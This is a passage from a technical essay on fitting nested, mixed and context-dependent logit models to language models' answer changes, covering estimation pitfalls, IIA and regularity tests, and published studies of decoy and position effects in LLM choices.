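McFadden describes a two-step method. The analyst fits multinomial logit within the groups, uses the result to compute the inclusive values, and then fits a second logit for the choice between groups. The coefficient on the inclusive value is λ. For the grouping of current answer against switches, this works out neatly:

1. Take only the transitions in which the answer changed, and fit multinomial logit to where they went. This gives each answer a score z, which estimates its utility divided by λ, without the bonus for being the current answer.
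2. For every transition, compute the inclusive value I of the answers that the language model could have switched to.
3. Fit a two-outcome logit for whether the answer changed:

log-odds of switching = λ × (I − z of the current answer) − s

Here s is the bonus for the current answer, as in the utility function for peers. The slope measures how strongly the decision to leave an answer responds to the appeal of the alternatives. In multinomial logit the slope has to be 1. A slope near 0 means the language model leaves its answer at about the same rate however good the alternatives are.

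In the running example, A has a score of ln 3 and the other answers have scores of zero. From B, the alternatives have an inclusive value of ln 5, so I − z is 1.61. From A, I − z is zero. The language model leaves B half the time, so the log-odds of leaving B are zero. If it leaves A 17% of the time, the log-odds of leaving fall by 1.61 from row B to row A, and the slope is 1. If it leaves A 31% of the time, they fall by 0.80 and the slope is 0.5.

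This comparison works only if A and B have the same bonus. If A's bonus is smaller than B's, the slope will be wrong, and if every answer has its own bonus, these two rows can't determine λ. Varying the peers helps because it changes the inclusive value while the current answer stays the same. With λ at 0.5, peers who add 1 to A's utility raise the log-odds of A against D by 2, but those of A against B by only 1.2. With a fixed list, however, a weaker peer effect on the choice to leave B could produce a similar gap.

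Choices from a fixed list of options reveal little about the utilities and nesting behind them, as a simulation by Betancourt shows. The simulation drew 15,000 choices among ten options from a nested logit with three groups and λ values of 0.65, 0.4 and 0.8. Plain multinomial logit matched the choice probabilities very well but got the utilities badly wrong. Fitting the correct nested model to the same data was harder, because the choices mostly determined the ratio of each utility to λ, not the two separately. Betancourt then estimated the ratios directly, which removed the worst numerical problems, but fitting was still slow.

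Two-step estimation is simple, but McFadden notes that it is somewhat less precise than fitting everything at once. The second step's ordinary standard errors are also wrong, because they don't account for the error in the estimated inclusive values. Maximizing the full likelihood avoids both problems. For a single λ, the likelihood-ratio test of whether λ is 1 has a 5% cut-off of 3.84 if the software allows λ to go above 1, and 2.71 if it doesn't.

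### A trap in the software

Programs have used two different formulas under the name "nested logit". *Structural choice analysis with nested logit models* (Heiss, 2002) compares them. One divides the utilities within a group by λ, as in the derivation above. The other, which the statistics program Stata 7 used, leaves out the division. Without it, adding a constant to every utility changes the probabilities, which can't happen when an agent picks the answer with the highest total.

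Dividing by λ matters whenever one coefficient, such as the effect of a peer, is meant to apply to all answers. Without the division, the true peer effect in each group is proportional to that group's λ, so peers have a larger effect in groups whose answers are less alike. Heiss can think of no utility model in which this restriction would make sense. In his data on travel choices, the λ values of two groups were 0.55 and 4.80 with the division and 2.54 and 2.64 without it.

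The current answer forms a group of one, and in the correct formula such a group has no λ. The version without the division may still estimate a λ for it, which then measures a difference in coefficients rather than similarity. Setting that λ to 1 doesn't solve the problem. An analyst who puts the current answer in one group and the switches in another should therefore check which formula the program uses.

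### Estimates above 1

The estimated λ can exceed 1, and Herriges and Kling (1996), in *Testing The Consistency of Nested Logit Models with Utility Maximization*, report that applied researchers often get estimates that break the rule. A λ above 1 means that answers in a group are worse substitutes for each other than for answers outside it. It can also mean that adding an answer raises the probability of others in its group. With λ at 2 for the switches, adding C to a list of A, B and D would raise the probability of A from 0.293 to 0.300, which is impossible in a random utility model with fixed utilities.

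An estimate slightly above 1 need not be fatal. The limit of 1 guarantees consistency with utility maximization for every imaginable set of utilities, and Axel Börsch-Supan argued in 1990 that the model only has to behave well for the utilities that actually occur. Herriges and Kling corrected and extended his conditions. In the form that Gil-Moltó and Hole give, with P for the probability of the group, the limit for a group of two is

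λ ≤ 1 / (1 − P)

and a group of three or more must also satisfy

λ ≤ 4 / (3(1 − P) + √((1 + 7P)(1 − P)))

In the row from B, the three switches have a combined probability of 0.5, so λ may be as high as 1.33. In the row from A, their combined probability is only 0.17, so the limit is 1.04. A single λ for all rows must not exceed the lowest limit. The probabilities also change with the peers' answers, so the analyst has to check every condition they want to forecast. Kling and Herriges (1995) compare three ways to make such checks, using anglers' choices in southern California, and add a Bayesian method that can impose the limits during estimation.

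A λ above 1 may fit well, and Kovach and Tserenjigmid point out that it can have a sensible meaning because some options complement each other, as when a second wrong answer exposes a flaw in the first. But if adding one answer really does raise the probability of another, it is more natural to model the effect of the list of answers on the utilities directly.

### Wrongly chosen groups

An estimate of λ far above 1 usually means that the groups are wrong. Heiss's data cover 210 travellers between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne, who could go by train, bus, car or plane. With train and bus in one group and car and plane in the other, λ was 0.54 for the first group and 4.88 for the second. A value of 4.88 would be acceptable only if car and plane together had a probability of at least 0.80. Heiss concludes that car and plane shouldn't share a group.

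An analyst who chose groups by likelihood alone would pick this grouping, even though it makes no sense. Moving to it from multinomial logit raised the log-likelihood from −201.3 to −165.1, a likelihood-ratio statistic of 72, when 5.99 is enough for significance. When Heiss separated car and plane and kept train and bus together, the log-likelihood was much lower, at −182.6. This was despite letting the effect of travel time differ between public transport, car and plane.

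With choices from many lists, researchers can look for the groups in the data. Kovach and Tserenjigmid score each possible grouping by adding two averages. The first is the average squared change, from list to list, in the log-odds between members of the same group. The second is the average squared change in the log-odds between two groups when the lists differ only in other groups. The correct grouping scores zero apart from sampling error. The second average is needed because a group of one can never violate IIA, so the first alone would favour splitting the options into ever smaller groups.

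Four answers allow only 15 groupings, so an analyst can score them all. For longer lists, Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that an analyst needs to compare at most as many groupings as there are options. They tested the method on simulated choices among six options in two groups of three. The method found the right groups in every trial when the errors in the choice probabilities were small, and in 391 of 400 trials at the largest error they tried.

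For changes of answer, the analyst would have to run the method separately for each current answer, since the groups may differ between rows. The method also always returns a best grouping, even when no grouping is right. For example, unrelated labels moved Jev's odds, which shared noise can't explain, so no grouping of Jev's labels would bring the score close to zero.

### Answers that belong to several groups

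Some answers have close neighbours on two sides. On a scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", "agree" is close to "agree strongly" and also to the neutral stance, but those two are not especially close to each other. Separate groups can't represent this. Cross-nested logit lets groups overlap by giving each answer an allocation to every group it belongs to, and the allocations add up to 1. The answer's probability is the sum of its chances of winning through each group:

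P(j) = sum over groups of P(group) × (share of j in the group)

The shares and group probabilities have the same form as before, but each weight exp(V_j) is first multiplied by answer j's allocation to that group.

Suppose a language model estimates a percentage, the prompt offers 50, 60, 70 and 80, and all four have equal utilities. Put each pair of neighbours in a group and add a one-member group at either end, so that every answer belongs half to one group and half to another. With λ at 0.5, the probabilities are 0.27, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.27. If the prompt drops 60, the remaining answers change as follows:

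| Answer | With 60 listed | Without 60 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 35% |
| 70 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15% |

Under IIA, all three would gain 29%. With overlapping groups, most of the freed probability goes to 50 and 70, which seems far more plausible for an ordered scale.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that cross-nested logit can reproduce any set of choice probabilities if the analyst may choose the groups, allocations and λ freely. Data can therefore contradict the model only if the analyst restricts those choices. The groups should come from something known in advance, such as the order of the scale, and the allocations should be fixed or at least the same along the scale. Keeping λ at or below 1 also ensures that adding an answer never raises the probability of another.

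Even a sensible grouping can fit the data for the wrong reason. Galichon shows that nested logit is a kind of mixed logit in which each group gets a random bonus and the probabilities are averaged over it. In a log that pools many questions, the bonus may reflect differences between the questions. If a language model is sure of some answers and unsure of others, its switches will seem to share noise even when IIA holds for each question.

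## Mixed logit: when questions, agents or prompts differ

Suppose a log contains two equally common types of question, and the language model currently answers B on all of them. On easy questions, the weights for its next answer are 8 for the right answer A, 1 for B and 1 for C. On trick questions, where C is a popular misconception, they are 1, 1 and 8. IIA holds exactly for every question, but it fails when the two types are pooled:

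| Questions | A and B with C listed | Odds of A against B | A and B without C | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 and 0.10 | 8 | 0.89 and 0.11 | 8 |
| Trick | 0.10 and 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 |
| Pooled | 0.45 and 0.10 | 4.5 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 2.27 |

Removing C lowers the pooled log-odds of A over B by 0.68 nats. Of C's probability of 0.45, 0.40 comes from trick questions, where A and B are equally likely, so B's probability triples while A's rises by only half.

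In plain logit, the sum of the weights cancels from the odds. Betancourt shows algebraically that it does not cancel after the probabilities are averaged across questions, because the sum differs from one question to another.

A researcher can test whether pooling causes the change in odds by asking each question many times with and without C. If the odds change in the pooled data but not within any question, mixed logit is the right model. Bakshi and colleagues saw part of this pattern, since their near-copies shifted the odds less within a prompt than in the pooled choices. Differences between questions can't explain the shifts in Jev, because Rajput and colleagues measured those shifts separately for each text.

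### False memory

Pooling questions can also make a language model's next answer seem to depend on answers before the current one. Suppose there are two possible answers. On half the questions the model never switches, and on the other half it switches with probability 0.5 each time. For any one question, the next answer depends only on the current one.

In the pooled data, the model keeps its answer 75% of the time. A chain fitted to these data predicts that the model will give its original answer two steps later with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The true probability is 0.75, because it is 1 for the half of the questions on which the model never switches and 0.5 for the other half. An answer the model has just kept also seems firmer than one it has just switched to. The model keeps its answer 83% of the time after keeping it at the previous step, but 50% of the time after switching,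 because a kept answer is more likely to belong to a question on which the model never switches.

The error distorts forecasts of accuracy. If all the answers start out wrong and the alternative is right, accuracy reaches 25% after one round and stays there. The pooled chain also predicts 25% after one round, but then a rise to 37.5%, 44% and eventually 50%. A forecaster should run a separate chain for each type of question and average the results, rather than average the transition matrices first.

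### Averaging over coefficients

Let β stand for all the coefficients of the utility function, and let g(β) be the density that describes how common each combination is across questions, agents or prompts. In mixed logit, the probability of answer j is then

P(j) = ∫ [exp(V_j(β)) / sum of exp(V_k(β)) over the option list] g(β) dβ

The expression in brackets is the ordinary multinomial logit formula, and the integral averages it over the coefficients. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) trace the model to two 1980 studies of car demand. Train writes in a textbook chapter that the model became fully practical only when analysts could approximate the integral by simulation.

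The analyst has to choose the shape of g. A normal distribution is common, and a log-normal distribution suits a coefficient that must be positive, such as the effect of an agreeing peer. Betancourt shows that answers are closer substitutes when their utilities are positively correlated across questions.

The analyst must also decide what the coefficients vary with. If 100 agents answer the same five questions, some agents may rarely change their answers on any question, and some questions may be hard for every agent. A model whose coefficients vary only by agent will attribute some of the differences between questions to the agents, and vice versa.

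### Keeping a question's transitions together

If a question's coefficients last, all its transitions carry information about the same β. The likelihood should multiply their probabilities before averaging over β:

L(question) = ∫ [P(2nd answer | 1st, β) × P(3rd answer | 2nd, β) × …] g(β) dβ

In the false-memory example, the probability that the model keeps its answer five times in a row is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5⁵, or 0.52. Averaging each transition separately gives 0.75⁵, or 0.24. Averaging separately would give the same likelihood if the model switched with probability 0.25 on every question, so it can't be used to detect the two types.

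Some applications use a likelihood that averages each choice separately. *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation* (Schmidt, 2026) does this for shoppers who made many purchases. In its simulations, mixed logit's predictions didn't improve as shoppers bought from more product categories, but those of a rival model with hidden traits for each shopper and product did. The separate averaging may be one reason. Another may be that Schmidt generated the data from the rival model.

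The integral has no closed form in most cases, so software approximates it by simulation:

1. Draw several hundred sets of coefficients from the current estimate of g.
2. For each set, compute the logit probability of every transition in a question and multiply them.
3. Average these products over the sets, take the logarithm, and add up the results for all questions.
4. Adjust g and repeat with the same underlying random numbers until the total stops rising.

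With too few draws, the simulated log-likelihood is too low on average, because the logarithm is concave and the simulated probabilities are noisy. Analysts should therefore increase the number of draws and check that the estimates barely change.

Betancourt avoids the integral by estimating every β together with g in one Bayesian model, which gives the same inferences about g. In one example, though, the sampling algorithm had numerical problems until Betancourt rewrote each agent's coefficients as standardized deviations from the average. Whether this works better than the original form depends partly on how much data there is for each agent.

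### Latent classes

If g allows only a few values of β, the integral becomes a weighted sum, and the model is called a latent class model. The easy and trick questions are two classes. The analyst estimates each class's coefficients and its share of the questions without knowing which questions belong to which class.

The fitted model can then classify individual questions. If the language model moves from B to A on a question, the probability that the question is easy rises from 0.50 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. For that question, the forecast probability of A without C is 0.85, compared with the pooled 0.69.

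The number of classes should depend on how well the model predicts held-out questions. McFadden and Train cite simulation studies in which a fairly small number of classes captured quite complex variation. Classes are also convenient for networks, because the mean-field equation can track the share of agents giving each answer separately for each class. With three answers and three classes, it tracks nine shares instead of three.

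### How flexible is mixed logit?

McFadden and Train proved that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired, under these conditions:

- The number of options has an upper limit, and the recorded features of options and choosers stay within closed, bounded ranges.
- The options on a list differ in their recorded features, and can't become indistinguishable in the limit.
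- The true utility is a bounded, continuous function of recorded and unrecorded factors, and the unrecorded factors vary smoothly with the recorded ones.
- Exact ties have probability zero.
- Tastes don't depend on which options are on offer.

For any tolerance, such as 0.01, some mixed logit then gives probabilities within that tolerance of the true ones for every chooser and every option list. The proof approximates the true utility with a polynomial whose coefficients vary at random. It then adds Gumbel noise, which makes the model a mixed logit, on such a small scale that it rarely changes which option is best.

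The last condition limits how the theorem applies to language models. If listing C changes the utility of B, there may be no mixed logit that closely approximates the model's choices.

McFadden and Train also note that their theorem doesn't tell an analyst which distribution or how many polynomial terms to use, and that the data may not determine the coefficients. In one extreme case, the best fit has no Gumbel noise, so the estimates grow without bound. They consider this rare in practice. It is more likely with a language model at temperature zero if the model gives the same answer every time it sees a question, because all the variation is then between questions.

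*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) gives an exact condition for mixed logit to approximate every random utility model on all the shorter lists drawn from a fixed set of options: the options' feature vectors must be affinely independent. This means that no option's features are a weighted average of the others', even with negative weights. In nearly all cases, the number of features must be at least the number of options minus one. Adding a fixed constant for each option doesn't help.

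A mixed logit can be too restrictive if too few of its coefficients vary. For example, it might code "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" as −1, 0 and 1, give each stance a fixed constant, and let only the coefficient on this code vary between questions. The weight of "neutral" is then always the same multiple of the geometric mean of the other two weights. So whatever distribution the coefficient has, "neutral" can't be the most likely answer on some questions and the least likely on others. Letting the constant for "neutral" vary as well removes this restriction.

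The running example has the same problem if only the bonus for the current answer and the effect of peers vary, because that gives two features for four answers, which need at least three. Letting the baseline utilities of A, B and C vary between questions provides those three.

*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* examined sales of four DVDs described by two features, and found that mixed logit couldn't closely approximate half of the possible preference rankings. No choice of distribution allowed much substitution between the first and third DVDs. In a hypothetical market built on this example, a retailer who trusted the model could drop the wrong product and lose a quarter of its customers. Mixed logit has the "unrestricted substitution patterns" described in Train's summary only if enough of the coefficients vary.

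McFadden and Train also offer an alternative to the information matrix test for varying coefficients. The analyst computes artificial variables from the plain logit fit and adds them to the model. If they improve the fit significantly, the coefficients probably vary.

### What the data must contain

You can't detect a mixture from one transition per question under a single condition. Plain logit fits the pooled probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 exactly, with weights of 4.5, 1 and 4.5. Repeated transitions on each question help because, in a mixture, answers to the same question resemble each other more than a single set of coefficients allows. Varying the peers and option lists also helps, because different types of question respond differently to those changes.

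Researchers can repeat a question more easily with a language model than with a person, who remembers having answered before. They can restart the model from the same conversation 50 times. Each reply then comes from the same row with the same history, so the effects of remembering earlier repetitions can't be mistaken for differences between questions.

Even with plenty of data, some parameters can't be separated. Suppose the current answer and the group of switches each have their own random term. Only the difference between the terms affects the choice, so Betancourt's analysis implies that the data determine the sum of their variances but not each variance separately. The analyst should fix one variance at zero.

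### Sticky answers or lasting differences?

A language model may keep an answer because it has already given it, or because the question makes that answer likely every time. Economists call the first cause "state dependence" and the second "unobserved heterogeneity". James Heckman studied how to tell them apart.

Suppose the language model has no tendency to keep its answers. On half the questions it answers A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and on the other half the probabilities are reversed. Each reply is an independent draw. In the pooled data, A follows A 82% of the time and follows B 18% of the time. A plain logit fitted to these data would multiply the current answer's weight by 4.6, although the true multiplier is 1.

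Getting the model to say A once makes later A's more likely if answers are sticky, but has no effect on later answers if the repetition comes only from differences between questions. Lasting differences between agents could likewise explain why Tak and colleagues found that an agent's initial choice still mattered after accounting for its latest one.

Mixed logit can estimate both effects together, but it has to account for the link between the first answer and the type of question. In the example, a question that starts at A has a 90% chance of favouring A. An analyst who assumes both types are equally common whatever the first answer will mistake this link for stickiness. McFadden and Train call this Heckman's initial values problem. The error should shrink as the sequences get longer, because later answers reveal the type of question.

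They describe one solution, a latent class model in which the class shares depend on the first answer. Here the shares would be 90% and 10% after A, and 10% and 90% after B. The predicted chance that A follows A is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, with no bonus for the current answer. They link this approach to work by Heckman and Burton Singer, which avoids assuming a particular shape for the distribution of lasting differences.

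With a language model, the researcher can also assign the first answer at random by writing it into the conversation. In the example, the next answer would then be A half of the time whether the assigned answer was A or B, so the bonus would be correctly estimated at zero. However, a language model may be less likely to change an answer it reached through its own reasoning than one the researcher inserted.

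### Does one language model need a mixture?

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* argues that mixed logit is "not conceptually warranted" for a single language model. The study gave each model 240 choices between two hotel rooms and fitted multinomial logit separately for each model and prompt. According to the paper, economists use mixed logit because people have different tastes, but here one model with fixed settings makes every choice, so differences between its answers are sampling noise.

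This is reasonable for estimating average trade-offs under one prompt, which was the study's purpose. IIA also imposes no restriction when each choice is between only two rooms. But the argument holds only if a population of choosers is the only possible source of variation. The main experiments ran at temperature zero, where, according to the same passage, the random term reflects unobserved variation between the choices. That variation could also affect the coefficients.

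The study's results show that the coefficients can depend heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.3 (70B)'s estimated willingness to pay for access to the hotel club was an extra HK$1,874, but only HK$864 when the description of the club was shorter. It rose to HK$9,746 when the prompt described the user as a business traveller whose company was paying. Paraphrasing the prompt even changed the sign of some of Llama's estimates, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's were fairly stable.

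Some of these differences can be modelled without mixed logit. The researcher knows which prompt described a business traveller, so that effect can go into the utility as an ordinary variable. Random coefficients are for unrecorded differences, such as which wording happens to make a particular question easier. The study ran every choice ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Repeated answers like these could show whether the choices differ consistently in ways that the recorded features don't explain.

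The case for a mixture is stronger in networks. Jain and colleagues assume the same coefficients for all agents with the same number of neighbours, which keeps their mean-field equation tractable. They leave agent-specific random coefficients to future work. But their utility function apparently omits the supporting, misleading or irrelevant text that each agent received in their forecasting test.

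An agent with a misleading text is likely to keep returning to the wrong answer. In a model that omits the text, this would look like a general tendency to keep the current answer. Since the researchers assigned the texts, they could fit separate coefficients for the three groups without inferring the classes.

The questions seem to differ as well. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues asked a network of agents ten questions about news events, each in eight wordings. On one question, the final share of truthful agents was at least 0.99 for every wording. On another, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. They conclude that networks are generally robust to wording, which is fair for most of the ten questions. The evidence that the coefficients vary is only indirect, because agents influence each other and the final shares can therefore exaggerate differences in the coefficients.

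### Variation that leaves IIA intact

Differences between questions break IIA in the pooled data when C's probability is correlated with A's share of the remaining probability. In the first example, C has a probability of 0.8 on trick questions, where A and B are tied, and 0.1 on easy ones, where A is far ahead. Without such a correlation, removing C would leave the pooled odds of A against B unchanged, even if the questions differed a great deal.

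One distribution guarantees this for every list. Suppose each answer's weight varies independently between questions and follows a gamma distribution, a family of distributions for positive numbers. Each answer has its own shape parameter α, but the scale is the same for all. Dividing the weights by their sum gives probabilities that follow a Dirichlet distribution, with averages

average P(j) = α_j / (sum of α over the option list)

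If the gamma shapes for A, B, C and D are 3, 5, 1 and 1, the average probabilities are 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10, which match the row from B in the running example. Removing C leaves three independent gamma weights with the same scale, so the averages for A, B and D become 3/9, 5/9 and 1/9, as in plain logit. Shapes of 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 give the same averages, but the standard deviation of A's probability across questions rises from 0.14 to 0.32. A pooled test of IIA would pass in both cases.

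Repeated answers would still reveal the variation. Two separate replies from B would both be A with probability 0.09 if the coefficients were the same for every question, and with probability 0.195 under the larger variation. So the check for false memory is still needed after a model passes an IIA test.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses a Dirichlet distribution to model language models that debate a question. Each agent has a positive number α for every answer. To reply, it draws a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution and then draws an answer from them. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of an answer is its α divided by the sum of the agent's α's, which is Luce's ratio rule. IIA follows if removing an answer leaves the other α's unchanged, but the study didn't test whether it does. Because each reply uses a new Dirichlet draw, replies with the same α's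 are no more alike than replies from fixed probabilities.

In the debate model, peers add to an answer's weight, α, whereas in logit they multiply its weight. After each debate round, an agent adds 1 to an answer's α for every agent that gave it, including itself. Suppose an agent that answered B has α's of 3 for A, 5 for B and 1 for each of two other answers. If it sees four peers answer A, its α's become 7, 6, 1 and 1, and its probability of answering A rises from 0.30 to 0.47.

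This difference changes the forecast for a group. Choi and colleagues prove that if an agent's peers are on average as likely to be right as the agent itself, its expected probability of being right doesn't change from one round to the next. So debate doesn't amplify an early lead on average, whereas peer influence in the running example's logit network turned a majority into a near-consensus. In their experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds. Across seven benchmarks, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% accuracy with a majority vote and at most 73.8% after debate.

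Adding up peers' answers can't explain every result, however. If an agent sees four peers and gives each the same weight, changing one peer's answer raises an answer's probability by less than 25 percentage points. When Hao and colleagues raised the number of correct peers from one to two, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 47 points. The logit form has no such limit, so it is the better starting point where one more peer can have a large effect.

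## When the option list changes the utilities, and how to choose a model

Nested and mixed logit both assume that a new answer competes with the existing ones without changing their utilities. Suppose C joins a list of A, B and D. If A wins on the longer list, its total is higher than those of B, C and D, so A would also have won without C. Adding C therefore can't raise A's probability, a property economists call regularity.

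The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the noise or on whether answers share it, so regularity holds in every random utility model with fixed utilities. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) also points out this limit. It applies to nested logit with λ between 0 and 1, and to mixed logit, because an average can't rise if none of the probabilities in it rise. If listing C raises A's probability by more than noise and order effects can explain, neither model can fit the result, whatever groups or distributions the modeller chooses.

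Language models are not guaranteed to satisfy regularity. The whole list is in the prompt, so the text of C can affect the score of A. For example, C might expose a mistake in B or make A look moderate by comparison.

### The regularity check

The check compares the probability of each existing answer before and after a new one joins the list. In the row from B, take the earlier case where listing C exposes a flaw in B and lowers its utility by 1:

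| Next answer | Without C | With C, fixed utilities | With C, flaw exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.439 |
| B | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| C | – | 0.100 | 0.146 |
| D | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.146 |

In the last column, A and D both have higher probabilities than they had without C, which violates regularity. A researcher needs about 260 answers from each list to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in A with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Testing A, B and D together requires dividing the 5% by three, which raises the number to about 370.

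The researcher can pool questions for this check, as long as every question appears with both lists. If each question obeys regularity, so does the pool. But the pool can still obey regularity when some questions violate it, because a fall on some questions can cancel a rise on others.

Averaging over all orders works well for many purposes, but here it can falsely suggest that a new option changed the utilities. Suppose a language model never picks the option in second place. On a list of A and B, A then gets 0.50 on average over the two orders. Now add a poor option Z and average over all six orders. When Z is second, the model chooses between A and B and picks A, say, 90% of the time. When B is second, it chooses between A and Z and always picks A. When A is second, it never picks A. A's average rises to (0.9 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.63, even though Z changed no answer's utility. Adding the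 new option at the end, while the old ones keep their positions and letters, avoids this problem.

Position can also matter more as the list grows. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that probability shifted towards earlier options on longer lists, and that the bias persisted when the researchers reversed the index labels. An early option can therefore gain probability on a longer list just because of its position. If the gain disappears when the option is moved further down, the logit model needs a position effect that depends on list length rather than a term for the new option's content.

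Temperature can also cause false alarms, because Laya's temperature falls from 1.91 with two options to 1.00 with six. Suppose there are two options, and the top option's raw score is 2 higher than the other's. The top option's reported probability is 0.74. If we add four options with raw scores 6 below the top option's, its reported probability rises to 0.87, although the first two raw scores haven't changed.

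### Which published failures violate regularity?

When an option is added, the odds between the existing options can shift even if all their probabilities fall. A failure of IIA is therefore not enough to show that the option list changes the utilities, and neither is a change of favourite. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) defines a decoy effect as a tendency to choose one brand from a list of two but the other once a third, inferior brand is available. If adding the third brand moves the probabilities of the first two from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.30 and 0.40, the favourite changes even though both probabilities fall.

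The most direct evidence of a violation comes from two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked both to choose between job candidates. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the other had six and three. A decoy candidate with two and five years was worse than the first candidate in both respects, but worse than the second in only one. Adding such a decoy made the first candidate more likely to be chosen in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five of six for GPT-4. A detailed warning about the effect didn't reliably reduce it.

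Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over all orders, so a position artefact like the one in the example above could have contributed. But when they instead used decoys worse than the second candidate, the first candidate's probability fell. The artefact would help the same candidate whichever decoy joined the list, so a real context effect is the better explanation.

The evidence for Jev is indirect, because *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* leaves a regularity test to future work. Its averages for paraphrases are consistent with regularity. The right label's probability fell slightly, and that of the wrong label's original wording fell from 0.344 to 0.236. Unrelated labels took almost no probability, but the typical shift they caused would move one of two evenly matched labels from 0.50 to about 0.55, which suggests violations in both directions on individual texts.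 The averages also suggest a violation on the longest lists, where 253 unrelated labels took 6.8% of the probability and the average shift was 0.31 nats against the right label. Under those conditions, a wrong label that started at 0.34 would rise to about 0.39.

The portfolio experiments in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* probably contain violations too. Gemma 4's implied shift is 2.7 nats. With a shift that large, a bad third investment added to two evenly matched ones would have to take 47% of the choices to keep either original's share from rising, but the language models generally rejected such investments.

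Other IIA failures provide little evidence about regularity. The odds shifts in Laya are compatible with it, because the added options also take probability. The fruit example from Corrêa and colleagues can't test regularity, since both lists had three foods and neither list contained the other.

More recent systems may also show decoy effects. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Bösch found one in agents that operate screens. The 2026 paper's own experiment tested other influences on 3,600 simulated shoppers. More reasoning made the agents less susceptible to preselected defaults but more susceptible to information about what other people chose. So a modeller shouldn't assume that reasoning removes context effects, especially when the prompt shows peers' answers.

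All this evidence concerns single choices. When a language model has just answered B, listing a worse version of B might make it more likely to keep that answer, so studies of answer changes should test separately for this effect on the current answer.

### Adding a term for each pair of answers

When the check fails, the modeller can let each listed answer raise or lower the utilities of the others:

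V(j on this list) = v_j + sum over the other listed answers k of c_jk

Here v_j is answer j's own utility and c_jk is the effect of listing k on the utility of j. The probabilities are still a softmax of the total utilities. In the regularity example, c_BC is −1 and the other pairwise terms are zero. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) call this the context-dependent random utility model in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*. It is a restricted form of universal logit that leaves out effects that depend on a combination of other answers.

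With n answers, the model has n(n − 1) − 1 free parameters, or 11 for four answers, compared with three for plain logit. To reduce the number on long lists, Seshadri and colleagues give each answer two short vectors of r numbers, one for how it affects other answers and one for how it responds to them. They calculate the effect of one answer on another by multiplying the matching entries of the first answer's effect vector and the second answer's response vector, then adding the products. This version uses 2nr numbers in total.

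Lists of a single length can't identify the pairwise terms, no matter how many choices are recorded. For four answers, the full list and the four lists that each leave out one answer are enough to identify them. But these five lists have 11 free probabilities and the model has 11 free parameters, so it can fit them perfectly even if it is wrong. Testing the pairwise assumption requires more lists, such as pairs of answers.

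Seshadri and colleagues compared models on 5,029 commuting choices and 3,157 shopping trips in the San Francisco area, holding out a fifth of the data for testing. The pairwise model predicted the held-out choices better than plain or mixed logit, and the versions with short vectors did better than the full version. This is good evidence that the option list changes the utilities behind people's choices, but a test on held-out choices doesn't show how well the model predicts choices from new lists.

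A model with pairwise terms can extrapolate badly when the list contains clones, which are options with the same meaning. Suppose the prompt lists B in two wordings and the language model chooses by meaning. The pairwise term is then −0.69, which halves each wording's weight. With ten wordings, nine of these terms apply to each one, so its weight falls from 5 to 5/2⁹, or about 0.01. The combined probability of B's meaning falls to 0.02, when it should still be 0.50. Jev's behaviour also suggests that effects don't simply add up. If each unrelated label had an independent effect of similar size, going from 2 to 253 labels would increase the typical shift about elevenfold, but it only quadrupled.

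### Using features of the list

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, describe context through the average features of the list:

V(j on this list) = sum over features p of (θ_p + sum over features q of A_pq × x̄_q) × x_jp

Here x_jp is feature p of answer j, x̄_q is the average of feature q over the list, and θ_p is the ordinary coefficient on feature p. A_pq measures how much a higher average of q changes the coefficient on p. In hotel bookings, for instance, people who saw more hotels on sale were more willing to pay a high price.

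With d features, this linear context logit has d² + d parameters regardless of the number of answers, so it can make predictions for answers that weren't in the training data. Every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum. But Tomlinson and Benson prove that the data must include at least d + 1 lists with sufficiently different average features to determine the parameters uniquely.

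That condition is a problem for the two obvious features in a transition model, which are whether an answer is the current one and what share of peers gave it. If the list of n answers includes the current answer and all the peers' answers, both features average exactly 1/n, so the averages depend only on the list's length. The model then reduces to a bonus of s + s′/n for the current answer and a peer effect of b + b′/n. It needs only four parameters and two list lengths, and the modeller can still use it to test whether a language model keeps its answer more often when the list is long. To capture a decoy effect, the modeller needs features that describe the content of the answers.

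### Elimination by aspects and probit

Some models relax IIA more flexibly than nested logit but still obey regularity. In elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, each answer has a set of aspects with positive weights. The chooser draws an aspect with probability proportional to its weight, drops every answer without it, and repeats until one answer is left:

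P(j) = sum over aspects a of j of [weight of a × P(j among the answers with a)] / (sum of all aspect weights)

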